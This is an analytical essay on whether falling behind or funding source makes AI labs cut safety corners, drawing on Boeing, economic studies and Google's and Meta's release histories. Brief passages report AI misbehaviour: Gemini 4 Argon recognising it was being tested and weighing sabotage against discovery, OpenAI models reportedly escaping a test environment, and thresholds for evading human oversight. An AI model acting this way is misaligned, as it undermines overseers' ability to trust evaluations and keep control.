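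Many of Boeing's critics look further back, to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas to become Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees told the House staff that costs and schedules gradually came to matter more than engineering. These witnesses contacted the investigators on their own initiative, most presumably because they were unhappy with Boeing, and they were looking back after two crashes.

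The economist William Lazonick points to Boeing's payments to shareholders. From 2013 to 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends, together more than eight times what it had expected to save by re-engining the 737. The payments show that Boeing was not short of money when it rejected safety features and left faults unrepaired, but they can't explain the 2011 decision to re-engine, which came first.

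This explanation is about ownership and finance, so supporters of the funding hypothesis can cite the MAX as readily as supporters of the laggard hypothesis can. The two explanations are also compatible. A company that put shareholders first might have chosen the cheapest response to Airbus, where one with more patient owners would have accepted a few years of lost sales and built a new aircraft.

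Events after the MAX went on sale fit the financial explanation better. By March 2017 Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for it and was struggling to build aircraft fast enough. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, warned that production pressure was harming quality. He testified that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, the 737's general manager replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Pierson's concerns were about manufacturing, whereas the investigators traced both crashes mainly to the design of MCAS. But his concerns suggest that pressure at Boeing continued after its rush to compete with the A320neo.

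The third explanation is that the FAA delegated too much of its work to Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they complained about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, reached similar conclusions. The experts found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019), and thought the agency had assigned too few specialists (Insurance Journal, 2019).

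Delegation made Boeing's attempt to play down MCAS more likely to succeed, but it didn't give Boeing a motive to try. The FAA also made mistakes. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash came three months after the estimate.

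### How closely does Boeing resemble a trailing lab?

Boeing was months behind its one large rival, and both companies had years of orders to fill. Losing the contest over short-haul jets would have reduced Boeing's market share but not put it out of business. The MAX was also an odd choice for a company gambling to take the lead, because an all-new aircraft offered more to gain and more to lose. Boeing chose to update a familiar design, and the danger came from changes that it made and then played down.

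Boeing did not always respond to Airbus this way. When Airbus launched the giant A380 in 2000, Boeing soon dropped its plans for a larger 747. In 2004, the year after Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing, Boeing launched the 787 as an all-new design. If trailing Airbus reliably made Boeing choose the quick and cheap option, Boeing should have chosen it then too.

The 787 poses another problem for the laggard hypothesis because Boeing made similar mistakes on it while ahead of Airbus. The plane entered service more than three years before the Airbus A350, its closest new competitor, but regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. US accident investigators found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that FAA oversight had been inadequate, much as House staff later found with the MAX. However, the 787 was years late and losing money, so its engineers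 were under pressure too.

Aviation also had a regulator with the power to ground aircraft, although the FAA grounded the MAX only after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, about 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. AI labs have mostly decided for themselves when a model is ready, so a lab in Boeing's position would have had less need to mislead a regulator and less reason to fear that one would take its product out of service.

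## How much does the source of money affect safety?

Boeing had the money to develop the 737 MAX more carefully but paid tens of billions of dollars to its shareholders, so a company's wealth is a poor guide to its conduct. Its conduct also depends on who has a claim on the money and what they want in return. People who think funding drives safety at AI labs disagree about both, so they disagree about which labs to trust.

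### Patience and independence

Some argue that outside investors make a lab hurry. A start-up building frontier models usually spends much more than it earns, and releasing a new model attracts investors better than testing one for longer. Demis Hassabis gave a related reason for selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, telling the journalist Steven Levy that raising money had left him too little time for research. A parent company can free researchers from fundraising, but they may not use the extra time to work on safety.

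Others think a lab is more likely to cut corners on safety when it has a parent company. A conglomerate answers to shareholders and has an existing business to defend, while an independent lab can write a mission into its rules before it takes investors' money. Elon Musk complained in 2023 that OpenAI, which its founders had set up as a nonprofit to be a counterweight to Google, had become a profit-maximising company under Microsoft's control.

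Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. He returned within days. In May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist that a lab's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

A company with an existing business can also be more careful, because it has more to lose. A scandal that drives away some of a start-up's users could drive away a conglomerate's advertisers and customers, and draw regulators' attention in every market where it operates.

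### Airlines, factories and mines

There are too few AI labs to settle this by comparing them, but economists have studied money and safety in other industries. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested whether airlines have more accidents after a less profitable year, using records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and adjusting for differences such as flight length. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its expected accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

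The relationship became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average. That counts against the idea that the relationship is just due to some airlines having managers who are better at both making money and preventing accidents.

Small airlines seem to account for most of the effect of profit margins on accidents. In the basic model, Rose's estimate for small airlines is more than twice the average, and her estimate for large ones is almost exactly zero. But accidents are so rare that she could not rule out the same effect for airlines of every size. The difference is clearer for lesser safety incidents, which are much more common. An extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more incidents at large ones. Airlines have some discretion over which incidents they report, so these figures are less reliable than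 the accident counts.

Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to finance safety, or that the FAA may have supervised them more closely. If easier finance is the reason, a rich parent company could also protect an AI lab. If supervision is the reason, a large AI lab without a comparable regulator would not get the same protection.

Peter Madsen later found that airlines have the most accidents when their profits are close to target, which is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding. Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An airline's chance of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% its profits were above or below its goal. Rose looked for a steady relationship between profits and accidents, so she would not have detected a peak near the profit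 target.

Factory injuries provide much more data than plane crashes. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked US government injury records for individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt-to-assets ratio rose by one standard deviation, injuries the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt.

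Companies that borrow heavily may differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that suddenly changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and large swings in the price of oil. The events affected mostly different companies, and the results broadly agreed. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut a company's injury rate by roughly 8 to 12%, and by more at companies with more debt.

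Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. The benefits of a safety test at an AI lab are also hard to measure, since nobody can count the disasters it prevented.

But a rich parent company can run a division on a tight budget. Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of BP, then one of the largest companies in the world, where an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. US investigators partly blamed the explosion on a decision not to replace a worn valve, and attributed that decision to pressure to cut costs.

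Who controls a company also matters. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say over how a company operates. The resulting pressure made workplaces less safe. Cohn and Wardlaw, with Nicole Nestoriak, found that injury rates fell significantly after private-equity firms bought companies. They argued that leaving the stock market had relieved managers of short-term pressure. Buyouts usually add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier study linked to more injuries, so the change of owner may have outweighed the effect of the added debt.

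Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) gives more direct evidence of stock-market pressure. According to The Pump Handle, a public-health blog, the study compared injury rates at companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injuries and illnesses were more common in the first group, presumably because some of those companies reached the forecast by overworking people or spending less on safety. By that reasoning, a lab comes under a new kind of pressure when it lists its shares, even though the listing makes it richer. Google and Meta have been under that pressure throughout the AI race.

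In most businesses, the conditions that bring in more money also create more pressure to hurry. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated the two effects in American metal mines. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, because each hour spent on safety meant forgoing more valuable output. When a mine's cash flow rose without that added incentive to produce, injuries fell. The incentive to produce generally had the larger effect. A fast-growing AI lab resembles a mine in a boom, because it has more money for testing but also loses more sales for every week of delay.

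### The race to solve proteins

Unlike these studies, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures competition between rivals. It also has a comparison group with different incentives, so it comes closest to testing racing and institutions together. It studies structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins by growing crystals, passing X-rays through them and fitting a model to the resulting pattern.

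Biologists deposit the protein structures they determine in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on measures the researchers cannot manipulate. The archive also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the finished structure. Hill and Stein could therefore measure speed and quality separately.

In their model, a scientist chooses how long to work on a project, m, to maximise

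e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [π · θ₁ + (1 − π) · θ₂]

where P is the project's importance, Q(m) is its quality, which improves with time, and r is how heavily the scientist discounts the future. The chance of finishing first is π, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of credit for first and second place. Since P multiplies everything else, importance alone gives the scientist no reason to hurry. But important projects attract rivals, so each extra month of work is more likely to cost the scientist first place.

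Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance by using what scientists knew before they started, such as the organism it came from, to predict its citations. Using 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with those at the 10th. The more important proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Researchers finished their structures two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Among projects led by the same scientist, quality was also lower for more important proteins, so careless scientists choosing important proteins cannot explain the result.

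To check whether important proteins are harder to solve, Hill and Stein examined another 4,219 structures from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for the other laboratories, so they had much less reason to care about being first.

Ordinary laboratories and genomics groups did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins. As importance rose, quality fell for both, but much more steeply at the ordinary laboratories, and the genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition. If they are right, competition made the ordinary laboratories finish important proteins more than four months faster and lowered the quality of that work by 0.4 standard deviations. The true effect could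 be larger if the genomics groups were racing a little too. But the genomics groups also had larger teams and solved simpler proteins, and the comparison is valid only if importance would have affected both kinds of team equally without competition.

A survey experiment avoids that problem by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same thing expected to spend 11 months on it, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also scored 3.4% lower on planned quality checks. Results were similar in most of the other fields they surveyed, although people may not behave on a real project as they say they would on an imaginary one.

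Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again, but the best version appeared an average of 4.1 years after the original. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Applied to AI labs, the study supports the view that competition makes everyone less careful. It can't test whether falling behind makes a lab cut corners, because the scientists in the model don't know whether they are ahead or behind. It also doesn't directly compare sources of money. Hill and Stein put university and company laboratories in the same group because both want to publish first. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for the American genomics groups, also funds a great deal of university biology. Scientists with the same funder could therefore behave differently because it had asked them for different things.

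### What second place is worth

In Hill and Stein's model, scientists hurry more when second place is worth much less than first. Second place still has value in the field they studied, where Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication receive 21% fewer citations (*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, 2025). For an AI lab, the value of second place depends partly on who funds it. A parent company can fund a trailing division for years and sell its models to existing customers, while an independent lab that trails may lose its investors and then its staff.

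Inflection and Adept, two American start-ups founded in 2022, both lost much of their teams this way. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, but nine months later Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its employees. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of his team in June 2024. Adept said that continuing to build its own general-purpose models would have meant devoting significant attention to fundraising.

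A small calculation shows how funding and race position could combine. Suppose a fully tested model is worth 0.9 to a lab that finishes first, and a rushed one is worth 0.8 because rushed models fail more often. Rushing raises a trailing lab's chance of finishing first from 20% to 50%, and a leading lab's from 80% to 90%. A lab that finishes second keeps 80% of its model's value if it is a division of a rich parent company, and 20% if it is independent.

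A trailing independent lab can then expect 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32 if it tests fully and 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.48 if it rushes. The same calculation for each kind of lab gives these predictions.

| | Independent | Division of a rich company |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Tests fully (0.76 against 0.74 for rushing) | Tests fully (0.86 against 0.78) |
| Behind | Rushes (0.48 against 0.32 for testing fully) | Tests fully (0.76 against 0.72) |

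Only the trailing independent lab cuts corners. Neither race position nor dependence on outside investors explains this alone, because the other trailing lab and the other independent lab don't cut corners.

The figures are invented, and changing them changes the predictions. A trailing division also rushes if second place is worth less than about 69% of first. Its parent's executives might value second place that low if they expected the winner's AI to destroy their main business, and a rich parent would then provide no protection against rushing. A thin lead can make a leader rush too. If rushing raised the leader's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, an independent lab would rush but a division would not.

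An independent lab that is very far behind has little reason to rush, because it will almost certainly lose anyway. If rushing raised its chance of winning only from 1% to 3%, it would do slightly better to test fully. Selling the company or letting a richer one hire the team may be better still, and neither requires skipping a safety test.

The table's predictions for trailing labs are the opposite of what happened among the Japanese shipbuilders, where it was the large firms that became bolder after poor results.

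Departures like Inflection's and Adept's also distort comparisons between the labs that remain. Trailing independents tend to drop out while trailing divisions carry on, so the surviving independents are disproportionately near the front. If they are more careful than the divisions, the reason could be their position in the race rather than their funding. A trailing division also keeps releasing models long after an independent would have quit, so it could cut more corners in total even if it cuts fewer on each release.

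## Did Google's safety practice improve as it caught up?

Following one company over time avoids the bias that arises when trailing start-ups drop out. Google is the most useful example because its parent, Alphabet, funded its AI work throughout, while its place in the race changed several times. Google was well behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It led the Epoch index twice in 2025, for a few weeks each time, then fell back in 2026 and was competing for first place again that autumn. If its safety practice changed over those four years, a new source of money can't be the reason.

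Many other things changed too, though. Alphabet merged its two AI labs into Google DeepMind in April 2023, governments began to regulate AI, and the models became far more capable. Chatbots that answer questions also threaten Alphabet's search advertising business, so it had a commercial reason to hold them back until a competitor released one, and then to release its own quickly.

### Before and after ChatGPT

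Google had chatbots before ChatGPT but kept them from the public. It announced Meena in 2020 and judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of an April 2023 New York Times report. Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in 2021, and from August 2022 let small groups try it through a restricted app.

This caution fits the laggard hypothesis, since no competitor yet had a popular chatbot. But in 2020 Google blocked the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper on the dangers of large language models, and both had left by February 2021. Google's safety culture was already in trouble before the company fell behind, even though it was careful about products.

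In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the New York Times, reported that they also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met with the executives who reviewed new technology and told them to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who ran the group that reviewed products against Google's AI principles, described the meeting to her staff in a recording that the Times heard. She added that some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

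Gennai herself suggested compromises that month, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of the Bloomberg report. Google scored products on their readiness for release. Child safety still needed 100%, but Gennai said fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might need only 80 or 85% instead of 99%.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to some users on 21 March, about six weeks after Microsoft launched one in its Bing search engine. Employees who tried Bard before the launch found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and that its scuba-diving advice could kill. Nearly 7,000 people viewed a message in which one employee begged colleagues not to launch Bard.

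In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the matter told the Times that she deleted the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had then approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

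Gennai disputed the account of how she had handled the document, but not that her reviewers thought Bard was unready or that Google launched it anyway. That comes close to overriding a safety step, though Bloomberg also found that ethics reviews were voluntary for most Google products. The green lane and the lower fairness score would be clearer examples of corner-cutting, but the green lane was a proposal and the lower score was a remark in a meeting. Many of the witnesses were also unnamed employees who had lost an argument about the launch.

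Even so, this is the best evidence from Google's history for the laggard hypothesis. Google became more willing to take risks within weeks of a rival's success, while its owner stayed the same, and its executives gave competition as the reason.

### Failures and a framework in 2024

When Google released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, it published a technical report for each model the same day, with a section on safety. GPT-4 still led the index on both dates, so in this one respect Google was more careful than we would expect if falling behind made labs cut corners.

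In February 2024 Gemini's image generator produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google stopped it from depicting people. In May Google added AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to its search results in the United States. Some included advice to put glue on pizza or eat rocks.

Neither failure is clear evidence of corner-cutting, though both looked rushed. The image generator failed because Google had tuned it to show a range of people, to counter bias, without accounting for requests where a range made no sense. Google said it had tested AI Overviews extensively before launch, including with deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Better testing might have caught both faults, but no one has shown that Google skipped a test it had planned.

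That May, Google also published its first safety framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", which Google defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards. One level covers how much a model could help someone planning a major cyberattack. Google revised the framework in February 2025 and again that September, when it added a level for harmful manipulation.

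Another company had the better model on all three dates, so Google wrote itself stricter rules while it was behind. The timing suggests that two summits influenced it. The first version came out days before a summit in Seoul where Google and other developers signed safety commitments, and the second came out days before a summit in Paris, the deadline they had agreed for publishing frameworks. Writing a framework also takes little effort, and Google's allows it to take account of what other developers do.

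### The missing model card

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it was probably the best model in the world. The blogger thezvi reported in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* that it led by 40 points on Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. But Google published no model card with the release. The newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that even Meta published model cards.

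Google had promised the White House in 2023, and governments again at Seoul, to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini defended the missing model card by calling the model an "experimental" release, a word Google had also used about Bard. The label described Google's intentions, but the public could still use the model.

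On 2 April, Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". It published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release. An expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called the card "meager" and "worrisome". The card was six pages long and did not mention outside testers. Google added a mention of them twelve days later, without naming them.

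In a longer report in late June, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an "alert threshold" for cyberattacks, an early warning that Google sets below the critical level. The public had been using the model for about three months by then. Google had said in the April card that it would publish a report after the model's general release, so criticism alone doesn't explain why it did.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of a breach of trust. They asked Google to publish future safety reports on a fixed timetable, name every outside tester and treat a model as deployed once the public could use it (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The last request would have prevented Google from defending itself by calling a publicly available model "experimental". Google replied that it was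 keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among the testers. In April, it had not answered direct questions about the institute's role.

The episode fits poorly with the laggard hypothesis because Google's disclosure was at its worst just as it took the lead. Google published the model card on the day it lost first place to OpenAI's o3, so the card was missing the whole time Google led.

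Google was still behind when it decided to release the model without a card, so the hypothesis could explain that decision. Google was also about to overtake OpenAI, which put it in a position like that of the airlines that had the most accidents when their profits were close to target. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why the model still had no card over the next three weeks, because it was already out and publishing a card would not have slowed it down.

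Google put Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper model, on general release in early February 2025 and still hadn't published a model card for it in early April. A last-minute rush to take the lead doesn't explain that delay either. It seems more likely that Google had fallen behind on documentation across its whole range of models. None of this shows that Google reduced its testing, and Google insisted that it had tested its models before release.

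### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google's disclosure improved in the summer of 2025, before it retook the lead. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company last updated the cards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) on the day it released each model. This is good evidence that the cards were on time, since each must have been published by the date of its last update.

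The documents also became more detailed. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google said it was giving more information than in earlier cards, and it published a separate report assessing the model against its safety framework. Google DeepMind (2025) then named three outside testers of Gemini 3: Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Eight months earlier, it had mentioned no outside testers.

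By the summer of 2026 Google was behind again. It missed its own June deadline for Gemini 3.5 Pro and had released no top-tier model since February, according to The Blaze's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reportedly answered doubts about its standing by pointing to the unreleased Gemini 4. Google was clearly still trying to compete at the frontier, so if the laggard hypothesis is right, its safety standards should have slipped.

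The smaller models show slight signs of this. Google DeepMind's list dates the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to within six weeks of one another. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the previous model's card for the full limitations and acceptable uses. Referring back may be a sensible way to document a small upgrade.

Google was more cautious with its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 but at first gave access only to vetted cybersecurity specialists, through the Fairwind Program. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google planned to use these testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before expanding access. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government scheme for access to powerful models before release.

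The restriction lasted 13 days. Google then opened Argon to subscribers and developers, with added defences against people trying to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions (Punto Informatico, *Gemini 4 Argon*). On the same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) explained Google's precautions in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It is 217 pages long, while the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was six. Google wrote that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and dangerous biological information, or a lower-tier threshold for evading human oversight.

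The most detailed outside review, *Gemini 4 Argon* by thezvi, praises the length of Google's report but complains that many scores come with too little explanation to interpret. He also found that Google sometimes changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. In one passage he quotes, Argon's reasoning rejects sabotaging a piece of software because the incident would end up in a research paper.

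He also notes that labs increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement, instead of committing to act on particular results. That may be wise, since a single test can mislead. But it makes corner-cutting harder to identify, because a lab that has promised only to use its judgement hasn't committed to any specific step that it could be caught skipping.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after Argon's general release. Carbon scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and GPT-6 Astra on 57, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. It had lost first place by mid-November. Google again gave security specialists access first. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 10 November, 13 days after the model was announced.

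So Google held back the model that put it first for exactly as long as the one it had hoped would help it catch up. The equal delays suggest that Google followed a standard timetable rather than basing the wait on what testers found, although Carbon used much the same safeguards as Argon and may have needed less new work.

A lab also gives up less than it seems to when it restricts access. Google could publish Carbon's scores and claim first place immediately, while most customers waited. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that the announcement came with results showing weak growth in search advertising, and that Alphabet's shares fell nearly 10% after hours. With restricted access, Google could show worried investors a leading model before the public could misuse it.

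### Position, criticism, law or danger?

The table compares Google's position just before each release with what it published. Positions before Argon come from the Epoch index, except for Bard, which that index does not cover separately. The last two positions are rougher judgements based on other comparisons.

| Release | Google's position just before | Safety documents at release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
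| Bard, 21 March 2023 | Behind OpenAI | No model card | No card in Google DeepMind's list |
| Gemini 1.0, 6 December 2023 | Behind OpenAI | Technical report | None |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 February 2024 | Behind OpenAI | Technical report | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5 February 2025 | Behind OpenAI | None | About two months or more |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Behind OpenAI, then took the lead | None | 22 days for the card, three months for the full report |
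| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 | Behind OpenAI | Model card | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Behind OpenAI, then took the lead | Model card, with a framework report that month | None for the card |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | Behind OpenAI | Model card | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October 2026 (restricted from 30 September) | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic | Model card, with a 217-page report that month | None for the card after general release |
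| Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November 2026 (restricted from 28 October) | Probably just behind OpenAI and Anthropic | No card in Google DeepMind's list by 5 November | At least 8 days after restricted access began |

Google was probably behind before every one of these releases, including those that put it in front, because a lab has usually lost its lead by the time its next model is ready. Being behind therefore can't explain why Google published promptly in 2024, failed to in early 2025 and then recovered.

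The size of the gap between Google and its competitors varied, so it might explain the changes in Google's safety reporting, though it is hard to measure just before a release. But the rough pattern is evidence against the laggard hypothesis, that labs cut corners when they are behind. Google published technical reports on time when it was far behind GPT-4, neglected its model cards as it caught up, and produced its longest safety report after falling behind again. The thin-lead hypothesis, that labs cut corners when competition is close, fits little better, because Google published promptly with Gemini 3 Pro, when competition was at least as close as it had been that spring.

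The timing fits well with public criticism as the cause of Google's improvements. Google amended the Gemini 2.5 Pro card within two weeks of the complaints about it, and published a card on release day for every major model over the following year. It began naming outside testers within four months of the lawmakers' letter. But new laws arrived at almost the same time. From 2 August 2025, the day after Google released Deep Think, the European Union required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Google signed a code of practice under which developers report on those risks to EU officials. That September, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety information with each new frontier model, and it took effect in January 2026.

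Criticism explains Google's first improvements better than the laws do. Reports under the EU law go to officials, so the law gives only an indirect reason to publish a model card, and Google had improved before California's law applied. The laws may have done more than criticism to sustain the improvements, since journalists lose interest in a missing document sooner than regulators do.

Google most likely restricted the releases because the models had more dangerous capabilities. It did not restrict Gemini 3.1 Pro in this way, and it said it staged Argon's release to make such capabilities available safely. But other leading labs had already restricted their strongest models, and OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment. Google may therefore have been partly copying its rivals' caution, much as players in the 2026 race experiment seem to have copied each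 other's recklessness.

The comparison between Bard and Argon is less favourable to Google than it appears, because employees leaked what happened inside the company in 2023, while most of what is known about its testing in 2026 comes from Google itself. If an executive overrode a reviewer before Argon's release, the 217 pages might not mention it.

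## Did falling behind make Meta careless about safety?

Meta has also paid for its AI work with advertising throughout the race, but its position has changed more than Google's. In mid-2024 it released some of the strongest models in the world for free. Nine months later it released an embarrassing failure, and by October 2026 it was two points behind the leader on one index.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

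Until 2026 Meta published the weights of its main models, called Llama, so anyone could download and run them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which could work through hard problems about as well as OpenAI's best public model. Meta had long trailed OpenAI, and now it trailed in open models too. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta set up four "war rooms" to study how DeepSeek had done it, and that it postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because the model was weak at reasoning and maths. Meta was therefore not simply releasing models as fast as it could.

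Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its launch announcement, copied on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, compared the Maverick model with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, although Google had released the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro eleven days earlier. Meta also advertised a second-place score of 1417 on the voting site LMArena, but that score came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The version that people could download came 32nd. According to AI News, it lost to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024.

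LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer answers, with more formatting and emoji. LMArena complained that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and changed the policy. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the old rules had not specifically forbidden tuned versions. Critics also accused Meta of training the model on test questions, but nobody has proved it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, denied the accusation and blamed uneven results on differences between the services hosting the model.

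Meta had also been privately testing many models on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard, based on data crawled from LMArena. Nvidia had two in total. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates the result even if nobody tunes anything. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. But Meta's versions were presumably not identical, and a developer can have good reasons to compare versions.

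Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he left the company that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun didn't run that team, and he was not a neutral witness because he left at odds with Meta's strategy. He also blamed the model's failure on Mark Zuckerberg's pressure for speed, according to Windows Central.

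Meta was behind and made its results look better than they were, like the companies that misstated their accounts after a bad year. This is good evidence that Meta felt pressure to catch up, but only indirect evidence about safety, because nothing in the LMArena dispute shows that Meta skipped a safety test.

### Buying a way back

In the same interview, which The Decoder also covers, LeCun said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* gives the price as $15 billion, while other reports put it nearer $14 billion.

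The figures for individual pay are much less certain. That June, Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was losing staff to Meta, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating. The New York Times later reported a package of about $250 million over four years for one 24-year-old researcher, citing unnamed sources. Even the lower claims suggest that Meta was desperate for talent, but a company's decision to respond to failure by hiring expensive scientists is weak evidence about whether it will also take risks with safety.

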